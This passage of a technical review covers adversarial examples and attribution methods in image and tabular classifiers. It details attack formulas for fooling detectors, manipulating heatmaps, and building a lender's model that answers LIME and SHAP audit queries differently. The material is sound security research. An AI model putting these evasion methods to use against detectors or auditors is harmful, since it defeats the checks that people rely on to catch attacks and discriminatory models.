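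*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes two such methods. Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) use the closest adversarial example as the baseline and otherwise work as before. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) follows the path of the attack instead of a straight line, and adds up gradients until the label changes or the attack reaches its step limit. AttEXplore, a later method, also integrates along the attack's path but uses attacks designed to transfer between models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, extended it to AttEXplore++ and gave the common formula. If the attack passes through the points x⁰ = x, x¹, x² and so on, the attribution of feature i is

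Aᵢ = ∫ ∂L(xᵗ)/∂xᵢ dxᵢᵗ ≈ Σₜ Δxᵢᵗ · ∂L(xᵗ)/∂xᵢ

where Δxᵢᵗ is the change in feature i at step t. Added over all features, these attributions approximate the total rise in the loss.

In the three-feature example, suppose the attack is FGSM with ε = 0.1, applied to the score instead of the loss. The changes to the three features lower the score by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively. These amounts are the attributions, and they sum to the total drop of 0.35.

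With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gave (0.8, −0.3, 0.4). The adversarial baseline ranks the second feature above the third because the attack moves every feature equally far, so the scores depend only on the weights and measure the output's sensitivity to each feature rather than the feature's contribution. The negative score has also disappeared, because each step of the basic iterative attack is α times the sign of the gradient, which makes every term in the sum α|∂L/∂xᵢ|. The result is a saliency map accumulated along the attack's path, and it can't show that a feature counted against the decision.

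Nor does the method avoid an arbitrary choice. Changing the attack changes the baseline, and with it the explanation:

| Attack | Baseline | Attributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.1 | (0.3, 0.4, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.05) |
| Smallest ℓ2 | (0.286, 0.357, 0.771) | (0.229, 0.057, 0.014) |
| Smallest ℓ1 | (0.25, 0.3, 0.8) | (0.3, 0, 0) |

Sundararajan and colleagues warned against adversarial baselines when they introduced integrated gradients. A tiny perturbation can reduce a classifier's "elephant" score for a picture of a microscope to zero, but attributions computed from that baseline may include artefacts of the perturbation. They wanted a baseline without signal, so that the attributions would reflect only the input. A generated image can also serve as the baseline. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes MedXGAN, which edits the input with an image generator until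 the classifier's output is close to zero but the picture still looks realistic. This avoids invisible artefacts but makes the explanation depend on the generator.

Zhu and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and five networks. The table shows insertion scores (higher is better) and deletion scores (lower is better) for three of the networks, including MaxViT, a vision transformer.

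| Method | Inception-v3, insertion | deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | deletion | MaxViT, insertion | deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.227 | 0.027 | 0.112 | 0.023 | 0.530 | 0.172 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.293 | 0.021 | 0.233 | 0.018 | 0.643 | 0.112 |
| BIG | 0.357 | 0.036 | 0.227 | 0.040 | 0.527 | 0.176 |
| AGI | 0.423 | 0.042 | 0.379 | 0.045 | 0.608 | 0.166 |
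| AttEXplore | 0.461 | 0.029 | 0.412 | 0.031 | 0.588 | 0.129 |
| AttEXplore++ | 0.534 | 0.050 | 0.438 | 0.035 | 0.637 | 0.175 |

Adversarial baselines mostly improve insertion scores, often by a lot. But AttEXplore++ does worse than plain integrated gradients on deletion for all five networks, and SmoothGrad beats AttEXplore++ on both tests for MaxViT. Zhu and colleagues prioritize insertion because adversarial effects can distort deletion scores. Picard and colleagues' results suggest the opposite priority, since they found that most of the insertion score came from images far from the training data.

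Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to transferability. On ResNet-50, the insertion score was 0.302 when they used PGD to generate the path, and about 0.435 with either of two attacks that transfer better, MIG and GRA. This explanation is plausible, since a perturbation that fools several networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. However, both attacks also combine gradients from several points, which could help for the same reason smoothing helps SmoothGrad. MIG computes integrated gradients at every step, so the AttEXplore++ results for Inception-v3 rely on a method that itself needs a baseline.

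### Sufficient reasons and counterexamples

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines explanations that guarantee a model's prediction, which a high attribution does not. An explanation of a prediction is a set of feature values such that every input with those values gets that prediction. A counterexample is a set of feature values such that every input with those values gets a different prediction. Both must be minimal, so that dropping any value would break the guarantee.

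Suppose a bank grants a loan if the applicant has a steady job and low debt, or has a guarantor. (The rule has the same logical form as the running example in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*.) Refusal has two explanations and two counterexamples:

| Explanations of refusal | Counterexamples to refusal |
| --- | --- |
| no steady job, no guarantor | guarantor |
| high debt, no guarantor | steady job, low debt |

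Each explanation contradicts each counterexample on at least one feature. For instance, the first explanation and the second counterexample give different values for the job. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that this always holds. If an explanation and a counterexample didn't conflict, some input could match both, and the model would have to both refuse and not refuse it.

Either column is therefore enough to compute the other. We get the counterexamples by picking one value from each explanation and reversing it. Picking "no guarantor" both times gives "guarantor". Picking "no steady job" and "high debt" gives "steady job, low debt". We discard the other choices, such as "steady job, guarantor", because they include unnecessary changes. Logicians call the results minimal hitting sets, because each one "hits" every set in the other column. For an applicant with no steady job, high debt and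 no guarantor, the nearest adversarial example comes from the counterexample that requires the fewest changes, which is only adding a guarantor.

Ignatiev and colleagues also tried this on small networks that distinguish handwritten 5s from 6s in black-and-white images. For one 5, they let only 20 chosen pixels vary. They found 20 explanations, each a single black pixel that was enough to guarantee the answer 5. The only counterexample had all 20 pixels white, so an attacker had to erase every black pixel among them to change the answer.

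These explanations apply to every possible input. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes this result from a later one about a single input, which relates two families of feature sets. The first family contains the minimal sets that guarantee the prediction when their features keep their present values, and the second contains the minimal sets that can change it when their features are free to vary. Each set in one family is again a minimal hitting set of the other family. An attacker who may change k features needs only one set of at most k features from the second family, while an explanation must hold fixed at least one feature from every set in that family.

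### From robustness tests to explanations

If the remaining pixels of a photograph can take any value, almost the whole image may have to stay fixed to guarantee its label. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, therefore consider only inputs within a budget ε, which lets them compute explanations with tools built to search for adversarial examples:

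1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Free one feature, and ask whether any perturbation of the free features within ε changes the label.
3. If so, fix that feature again. If not, leave it free.
4. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11, changing the features of the three-feature classifier one at a time can lower its score of 0.3 by up to 0.22, 0.11 and 0.055 respectively. Letting the first feature vary therefore cannot change the answer. Letting the second vary as well could lower the score by 0.33, so the second has to stay fixed. The third can then vary, because 0.22 + 0.055 is less than 0.3. The explanation is the second feature alone, because no perturbation within the budget changes the answer as long as that feature keeps its value. Starting with the second feature would instead have given the first as the explanation. Both explanations are minimal,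 and neither includes the third feature, although the adversarial baseline gave it a positive score.

The tool must be a verifier, which can prove that no adversarial example exists, rather than an attack such as PGD. If the verifier runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the feature fixed, which preserves the guarantee but can make the explanation larger than necessary.

Verification is slow, which limits the size of network the method can explain. Earlier methods could explain networks with about 20 ReLUs. Huang and Marques-Silva explained aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300, but these have only five input features. By December 2025, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) had explained a network with about 230,000 ReLUs. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, the standard procedure took four hours per image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels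 fixed, in every case because the verifier had not reached an answer. The paper's own version, which lets unresolved pixels keep varying in later queries, took 74 minutes. It found actual label changes for 207 pixels and left another 249 unresolved. These are averages over three images, and the network had been trained to be easy to verify.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by using approximate bounds on the network's output to free many pixels at once. For a traffic-sign network, its explanations averaged 322 pixels and took 7 seconds, compared with 338 pixels and 185 seconds for the leading exact method. It also produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Its explanations are still guaranteed to be sufficient, but without a final exact check they may include unnecessary pixels.

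*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks. Finding the smallest sufficient set in a general network is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which most theorists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP. Explanation is easier for simpler designs, such as models that add up the outputs of separate small networks, one per feature. For these models, the method in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) needs a number of queries that grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

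The same tools can add a guarantee to a counterfactual. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, each explanation lists the features to change and the features that must keep their values for the new decision to be certain. For example, someone with a steady job, high debt and no guarantor learns that paying off the debt will change the decision if they keep the job. For small neural networks on the 21 datasets, which had about 27 features on average, an explanation changed an average of two features and had to hold another 21 fixed, so few were free to vary.

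### Faithful but unreadable

One objection to using adversarial perturbations as explanations is that people can't learn anything from a change they can't see. Someone who sees two identical-looking photographs of a cat, one labelled "cat" and the other "truck", still doesn't know why the first was labelled "cat".

Defenders of this approach usually reply that the perturbation is faithful to the model even if people can't interpret it. Anyone can run the model on the original and perturbed photographs and confirm that the label changes, whereas a heatmap highlighting a cat's ears can be wrong without anyone noticing. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that networks rely partly on patterns people can't see, an explanation limited to visible features would leave out part of what the model uses.

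The reply is sound, but one perturbation is a very incomplete explanation. Mądry and colleagues found many very different perturbations for a single image. Each reveals a fact about the model, but none identifies what the decision depended on. By the duality result, a sufficient explanation has to block every such perturbation, and no one can list them all for a large network.

In tabular data, the features already have names. In *EMAP*, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues (2019) trained a network to find the smallest perturbation that changes a model's decision, and offered that perturbation as the explanation. An explanation such as "owe 4,000 euros less" is faithful to the model and easy to read, but it may not be good advice.

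Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, tried to describe image perturbations in words. They trained a second model to predict named attributes, such as "red belly", from the attacked network's internal features. For a clean photograph of a painted bunting, it predicted a red belly and a blue head. After an attack made the classifier output "herring gull", it predicted a white belly and a white head. Saliency maps for clean and attacked images looked much the same. Gulshad and Smeulders (2020), in *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*, also showed the viewer a real photograph from the new class with the most similar attributes.

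These descriptions are readable, but they may not be faithful. The second model learns to match an image's features to the list of attributes for its class. If an attack moves those features towards "herring gull", the model will tend to report a white belly whether or not the classifier used the colour of the belly. The second model's output only partly follows the classifier's, though. At a budget of 0.01, the bird classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 31%, while the accuracy of classification by attributes fell by only about 20 percentage points. One could test whether belly colour mattered by recolouring the belly in the original photograph and seeing whether the label changes.

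## Can attributions help to build or detect attacks?

If an attribution shows which features an output depends on, an attacker can use it to choose which features to change. Attackers have used attribution scores to choose which pixels to change, and to choose internal features whose disruption also misleads other networks. Defenders have tried to use attributions to detect attacks, assuming that a perturbed image has an unusual attribution map.

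### Choosing pixels with a saliency map

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, built a targeted attack that changes few pixels. It starts from the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel. For a target class t, the adversarial saliency map gives pixel i the value

S(i) = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

if brightening the pixel raises the target's score Fₜ and lowers the sum of the other scores. Otherwise the value is 0.

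Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack evaluates pairs. In the paper's example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, while a second has −0.5 and −6. Each fails one condition, but their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, meet both and give a value of about 26.6. The attack sets the best pair to full intensity, recomputes the derivatives, and repeats until the network outputs the target class or a limit on changed pixels is reached.

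Because the formula adds up all the other classes, it can favour the wrong pixel. Take the photograph with scores of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for ship, and suppose the target is dog:

| | Cat derivative | Dog derivative | Ship derivative | Saliency value | Rate at which the cat's lead over dog shrinks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel A | −3 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 5 |
| Pixel B | 0 | 2 | −4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 |

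The map ranks B first, mostly because B lowers the ship score, which was already far below the highest score. If the derivatives stay constant, increasing A by 0.3 changes the label, while B must increase by 0.75 to do the same.

The attack still worked well on MNIST. Papernot and colleagues tried to turn each of 30,000 digits into each of the nine other classes, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. They succeeded 97.1% of the time, and the successful attacks changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. When they darkened pixels instead of brightening them, they succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

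People correctly identified the digits in 90% of the altered images with up to about 14% of pixels changed, compared with 95% of unaltered ones. But Tramèr and colleagues often changed which digit people saw by altering fewer pixels, so the number of changed pixels is a poor guide to whether the correct label stays the same.

An attacker without access to derivatives may choose some of the same pixels as an attacker with access. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, used a local search that needs only the network's outputs. In each round, the search alters candidate pixels one at a time, keeps the five that most reduce the probability of the correct class, and looks for the next candidates near those five. On ImageNet, it raised one network's error rate from 58% to 94% while changing about 0.4% of the pixels in each successfully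 attacked image.

The top tenth of the pixels in the saliency map contained more than 23% of the pixels that the search selected, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This overlap is modest. A saliency map describes the effect of tiny changes to the original image, whereas the search makes a series of large changes, each applied on top of the last.

### Disturbing features that several networks share

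An attacker who computes a perturbation on a substitute model wants to disrupt features that the target model also uses. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that networks trained for the same task all rely on features of the object, such as its shape, but that each also learns noisy features of its own. An ordinary attack disrupts both kinds, so part of the perturbation acts on features that the target may not have.

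Their attack, FIA, tries to find the shared features in a middle layer of the substitute:

1. Make 30 copies of the image and delete a random 30% of the pixels in each (10% when attacking defended models).
2. For each copy, compute the derivative of the correct class's score with respect to every feature in the layer.
3. Average the derivatives. Those that depend on fine details vary between copies and partly cancel out, while those tied to the object should remain.
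4. Use the averages as weights, and perturb the image to make the weighted sum of the features as small as possible.

The last step weakens features that support the correct class and strengthens those that count against it. Middle layers work best because early layers detect simple patterns that have little influence on the output, and late layers are too specific to one network.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, replaced these weights with a version of integrated gradients. Their attack, NAA, gives internal feature j the attribution

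Aⱼ ≈ (yⱼ − yⱼ′) · average of ∂F/∂yⱼ

where yⱼ is the feature's value for the image, yⱼ′ is its value for a black image, and the average runs over 30 points on the straight line between the two images. An exact calculation would need a separate gradient for every internal feature. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that two sets of derivatives, from the pixels to the feature and from the feature to the output, are uncorrelated along the line.

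The table shows their results with Inception-v3 as the substitute and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Each number is the percentage of attacked images that misled the model. NRDM disturbs the features of a middle layer without ranking them. The last two columns show results for Inception-v3 networks trained on perturbed images. The first was trained with perturbations computed on the network itself, and the second also with perturbations from other networks.

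| Attack | Inception-v3 (substitute) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained | Trained with several networks' perturbations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum | 100.0 | 41.1 | 32.7 | 22.9 | 16.0 |
| NRDM | 90.9 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 26.6 | 9.8 |
| FIA | 98.3 | 83.2 | 71.6 | 53.3 | 36.1 |
| NAA | 98.1 | 85.0 | 77.1 | 61.5 | 50.5 |

FIA doubles the success rate of the plain momentum attack against Inception-v4, but almost half of that gain comes from attacking a middle layer, since NRDM also does this and reaches 61.3% without any attribution. Against the network in the last column, NRDM does worse than the momentum attack, so the ranking of features accounts for all of FIA's improvement.

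A better substitute network can help about as much as a better attack. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the momentum attack misled Inception-v4 81.1% of the time when computed on the older network VGG-16, nearly as often as FIA did when computed on Inception-v3 (83.5%). FIA computed on VGG-16 succeeded 95.6% of the time.

The gains nearly disappear against stronger defences. With extra image transformations added to every attack, a network adversarially trained with PGD misclassified 41.8% of images under NRDM, 42.6% under the momentum attack, 44.9% under FIA and 46.8% under NAA. Most of these errors therefore probably depend little on the choice of attack.

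NAA also uses only part of the attribution. The black image's feature values are constants, so they drop out when the attack minimises the sum of the attributions. This leaves a sum of features weighted by averaged gradients, as in FIA, except that NAA averages over darkened copies of the image instead of copies with missing pixels. Sensitivity therefore guides the attack rather than contribution. Zhang and colleagues tried giving large attributions more or less weight than small ones, which would make contribution matter again, but equal weighting worked best.

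These results support averaging gradients, but they don't show that people would recognise the disrupted features. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks also share many fragile features, and some of these could also remain after averaging. In *DANAA*, a later attack, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compute attributions along an adversarial path instead of a straight line. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) uses FIA's averaged gradients to fine-tune targeted perturbations, moving the image's features towards the target class and away from the original class.

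### Looking for unusual attributions

A perturbation that changes the label must also change what the output depends on. In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) hypothesised that the wrong label depends on a few features with high attributions, whereas the evidence for a correct label is spread across more features. If so, removing the features with the highest attributions should change the label of an adversarial example but not that of an ordinary image.

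The detector computes integrated gradients with a black baseline, ranks the pixels with positive attributions, and blacks out the top few. It flags the image if the label changes. The table shows how often it flagged images.

| Images | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unperturbed | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71% to 76%, depending on the budget |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
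| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53% | 97% |
| Visible patches | not tested | 98% to 99.7% |

The detector works best on patches, which fit the hypothesis by design. A patch that makes a network output "banana" concentrates the evidence for that label in one place, and the highest attributions fall mostly on the patch.

For the other attacks, the false alarms are a serious problem. If 10 of 1,000 photographs sent to an ImageNet classifier were adversarial, at these rates the detector would catch between seven and ten of them. It would also flag about 327 ordinary photographs, so only 2% or 3% of its alarms would be real.

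A simpler explanation for the ImageNet results is that the detector may be measuring how close an image is to the decision boundary, not how concentrated its attributions are. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner examples usually lie just past the boundary, where almost any further change might reverse the label, while FGSM and PGD examples often lie further past it. Blacking out the same number of randomly chosen pixels would help to distinguish the two explanations.

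Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, measure the spread of leave-one-out attributions, which they compute by occluding one input value at a time. They use the interquartile range of the scores, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles, and found that it was usually larger for adversarial examples. This is a different sign of an attack from the one Jha and colleagues looked for, because the interquartile range grows when the scores of many ordinary pixels move apart and is hardly affected by a few extreme scores.

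The range at the output layer does not reveal adversarial examples that the network labels with high confidence. The full method, ML-LOO, therefore also measures the spread of attributions for neurons in hidden layers, and combines the measurements using a logistic regression trained on ordinary and attacked images. Yang and colleagues trained it on Carlini–Wagner examples for a CIFAR-10 network, then tested it on other attacks. The columns show the share of attacked images detected at thresholds that give false alarms on 1% or 10% of ordinary images.

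| Attack | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Attack, which sees only labels | 82% | 99% |
| DeepFool | 72% | 99% |
| Saliency-map attack | 45% | 99% |
| PGD | 21% | 65% |
| FGSM | 4% | 37% |

The detector again does best on attacks that stop soon after the label changes, like those it was trained on. Yang and colleagues also trained it on Carlini–Wagner examples with a range of confidence levels. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it then caught 97% of the high-confidence examples but only 34% of the low-confidence ones. The three rival detectors did worse on both. An attacker could exploit this weakness just by changing κ, the setting that controls confidence in the Carlini–Wagner attack.

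Adversarial examples also don't always have more widely spread attributions. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (2022) used a similar measure, the median absolute deviation, and flagged images when it was above a threshold in one test but below a threshold in another. Sometimes the attribution maps for original and adversarial images hardly differ, as with the bird photographs used by Gulshad and colleagues.

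### Attackers who know the detector

All the detection rates above come from attacks that tried only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both, for example by minimising

loss(x + δ, t) + λ · max(0, s(x + δ) − τ)

where t is the target class, s is the quantity that the detector measures and τ is the threshold for an alarm. The second term is zero once the image passes as ordinary. Against ML-LOO, s would include the interquartile range. Computing it exactly takes more than 3,000 runs of the network for one CIFAR-10 image, though an attacker could estimate it from a sample of pixels. Against the masking detector, the attacker could require the wrong label on both the perturbed image and its masked copy.

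An earlier detector used a second neural network to inspect saliency maps. Yang and colleagues object that an attacker can perturb the image to fool both networks. The logistic regression in ML-LOO could be attacked in the same way.

One attribution-based detector failed even without such an attack. AmI, short for "Attacks meet Interpretability", was a 2018 defence for face recognition by Tao and colleagues. It uses attributions to find the neurons that matter for features of a face, makes a copy of the network in which those neurons have more influence, and rejects any image on which the two networks disagree. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) reports that untargeted attacks that ignored the defence reduced its detection rate to 0%. AmI cannot detect an adversarial example to which both networks give the same wrong label.

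*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) disputes part of this result. It finds that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and that, with different ones, it still detects Carlini's attack. It also objects that Carlini counted only the attacked images that AmI missed. But choosing new settings after seeing an attack doesn't make a defence secure, because the attacker can then attack those settings. Research on the approach has continued, for instance in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025).

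Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) did test their detector, PASA, against an attacker who knew about it. PASA adds random noise to an image and measures how much the class scores and the integrated gradients change. It sets its thresholds using only ordinary images, so it doesn't need examples of attacks. On MNIST, noise changes the scores of adversarial examples more than those of ordinary digits, but on more complex images it changes them less. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a detector separates two groups across all possible thresholds. Against attackers unaware of the detector, PASA's area was on average 14% higher than that of comparable detectors on CIFAR-10 and 35% higher on ImageNet.

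Bhusal and colleagues report that PASA stays competitive when the attacker targets both of its measurements, and that targeting both takes more computation. This is better evidence than a test against attackers unaware of the detector, but it covers only the adaptive attacks the team tried. An earlier detector by Roth and colleagues also relied on how scores respond to noise, and Hosseini and colleagues later bypassed it with adversarial images whose scores responded to noise like those of ordinary images.

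## Can an explanation be changed while the prediction stays the same?

Suppose a model outputs the larger of its two features, f = max(x₁, x₂). The output is 0.50 at both (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50), but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) because only the larger feature affects the output. Changing each feature by 0.01, less than a third of the usual limit of 8/255 for images, therefore reverses the explanation without changing the prediction.

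The prediction depends on the function's value at the input, while a gradient explanation depends on its slope there. Curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, determines how much a small move can alter the explanation. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere. The function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink where x₁ = x₂, at which its slope changes abruptly. A deep ReLU network has many such kinks.

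Some attribution methods react less than others to the same move:

| Method | At (0.50, 0.49) | At (0.49, 0.50) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | (0.50, 0) | (0, 0.50) |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |
| Shapley values, baseline of zero | (0.255, 0.245) | (0.245, 0.255) |

Integrated gradients flip as well, because the whole line from zero to the input lies on one side of the kink. SmoothGrad and Shapley values also use points on the other side.

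### Moving a heatmap

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for such moves in image classifiers. Their attack tries to

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged label

where I is the attribution map and D measures how much two maps differ. They tried three versions of D. One rewards lower scores for the pixels that originally ranked highest, another rewards moving the map's centre of mass, and a third rewards concentrating the scores in a region of the attacker's choice.

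The search resembles PGD, but it needs the derivative of a gradient. In a ReLU network that second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the researchers replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation while computing the perturbation, then tested the result on the original network.

The attacks targeted saliency maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through the network. On 512 ImageNet photographs, the predicted labels never changed and the network's confidence hardly moved. Random changes of 8/255 per value left less than 30% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels in the top 1,000, and the attacks left far fewer. This low overlap exaggerates how different the maps look, though. Random changes reshuffled the top pixels but mostly kept the map's overall shape, whereas the centre-of-mass attack visibly moved it. In one photograph of a trailer truck,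 the targeted attack moved the high scores to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack.

Explanations based on training examples are fragile too. Influence functions estimate which training images affected a prediction most. After a one-step attack with ε = 8/255, an average of only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five. For one picture of a sunflower, the images identified as most influential changed from sunflowers to roses, although the classifier had become more confident in its sunflower prediction.

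Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set out to produce one particular map. They minimised

‖h(x + δ) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

where h is the attribution map, hᵗ is the map the attacker wants, and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. They tested six methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance scores back from layer to layer. For each method they took 100 ImageNet photographs and used the map of a second, randomly chosen photograph as the target. All labels stayed the same, the median change in the network's output was around 0.001, and the new maps closely resembled the targets. In their best-known example, the heatmap spells out the words "this explanation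 was manipulated".

### Can an attacker choose any map?

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that attackers can manipulate explanations arbitrarily, and others have repeated the claim. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey wrote that it is well documented that manipulation can produce arbitrary attribution maps while hardly changing the prediction.

The experiments support a slightly weaker claim. Nearly all the targets were maps that the same method had produced for other photographs. The attack had no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and the researchers instead checked afterwards that the images still looked alike. The maps an attacker can produce also depend on the gradients that exist near the input. Near (0.50, 0.49), the max function has only two gradients, and a linear model has only one.

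*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) suggests that an attacker's control over an explanation depends on the explanation method. Its experiment enforced an ℓ∞ budget and used randomly placed rectangles and circles as target maps, but the attack also changed the label. For class activation mapping (CAM), which highlights regions using a network's last convolutional layer, the manipulated map's average distance per pixel was 0.04 from the target and 0.50 from the original map. For plain saliency maps, the distances were 0.10 and 0.16. The attacker could draw almost any simple shape with CAM, but only a rough version with saliency maps.

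### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues also worked out how much a gradient map can change. The inputs that give the same output as x form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface keeps the prediction constant, but the gradient turns as the surface bends, which changes the explanation. If the surface were a circle of radius 1, moving 0.01 along it would turn the gradient by 0.6 degrees, while the same move on a circle of radius 0.01 would turn it by 57 degrees.

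For a network with smooth activations, they proved that

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

where h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the largest curvature nearby, and d is the distance between the two points along the surface. This distance can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two nearly identical images may be far apart in the sense that matters here. C depends on the network's weights. β controls the sharpness of the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which is a smooth version of ReLU. A large β gives almost a ReLU, and a small β rounds off the kink.

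The bound suggests a remedy that needs no retraining. The original network still makes the predictions, but the explanation is computed on a copy that replaces ReLU with softplus, with β at about 1. As Dombrowski and colleagues lowered β, the original maps reappeared in place of the manipulated ones. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, and they proved that the two methods are nearly equivalent for a network with one layer. Softplus smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50. Explanations from both methods were still much harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly.

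The drawback is that the smoothed copy is a different function. The max function equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and with β = 1 its smoothed version has a gradient of about (0.50, 0.50) at both points. This gradient is stable and sensibly describes two features that matter about equally. But the smoothed function outputs 1.19 at those points, while the original outputs 0.50, so the explanation describes a different model from the one in use.

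### Changing the prediction but not the explanation

An attacker may also want the reverse, a wrong label with an ordinary-looking explanation. Nielsen and colleagues argue that a map should ideally ignore harmless perturbations and change noticeably under an attack that changes the label, so that the map can serve as a warning. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker can suppress the warning by minimising

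loss(f(x + δ), t) + λ‖m(x + δ) − m₀‖²

within an ℓ∞ budget, where t is a wrong class, m is the attribution map and m₀ is the map of the unaltered image.

The researchers attacked two ImageNet networks and four ways of explaining them: saliency maps, CAM, a second network trained to predict maps (RTS), and a method that searches for the parts of the image whose removal most reduces the class probability (MASK). The joint attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96% to 100% of the images, nearly as often as PGD, which doesn't control the map. To compare two maps, the researchers divided the area shared by their high-scoring regions by the total area those regions cover. With PGD, this overlap with the original map was 0.21 for MASK and 0.29 for RTS. The joint attack raised it to 0.65 and 0.93. The attack also worked on a prize-winning classifier for seven types of skin lesion, with an overlap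 above 0.62 for every method.

In principle, the completeness of integrated gradients makes such an attack harder. If two maps explain the same class score, their totals differ by exactly the change in that score, so the map must change a lot if the score does. Zhang and colleagues derived a similar constraint but warned that it may be too loose to stop an attack. The constraint also disappears if each map explains whichever class the network predicts. For example, if the first map explains "cat" and the second explains "truck", their totals can be equal.

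An attack that fools one explanation method rarely fools another. The table shows the average distance between the explanation maps of original and attacked images. Each row gives the method that produced the maps, and each column gives the method the attack targeted. The PGD attack in the last column targeted only the label.

| Maps produced by | Attack on saliency map | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | PGD |
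| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

An adversarial image that preserves its saliency map still changes its CAM map about as much as an ordinary PGD image does. A defender could therefore compare several explanations, but an attacker who knows this could add a term for each of them to the loss. The team did something similar with feature squeezing, a detector that checks whether the label changes when the image is simplified. A version that smooths the image caught about 99% of the joint attacks on MASK and RTS. After the team added a term for the detector to the loss, it caught 16.5% of the attacks on MASK and 3.4% of those on RTS, and the maps still looked normal.

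### A model built to look fair

These attacks all change the input, but a model's owner can change the model instead. Suppose a lender wants to base loan decisions on race or gender, and a regulator will inspect the system with LIME or SHAP before approving it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how the lender could pass the inspection.

Both methods query the model with altered records, and many of these could never occur. LIME adds random noise to the features, so in the loan example it may ask about an applicant whose device is neither a computer (1) nor a phone (0) but 0.6. SHAP replaces some features with values from background data, which can produce combinations that no real applicant has. A model that recognises such queries can answer them differently:

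e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

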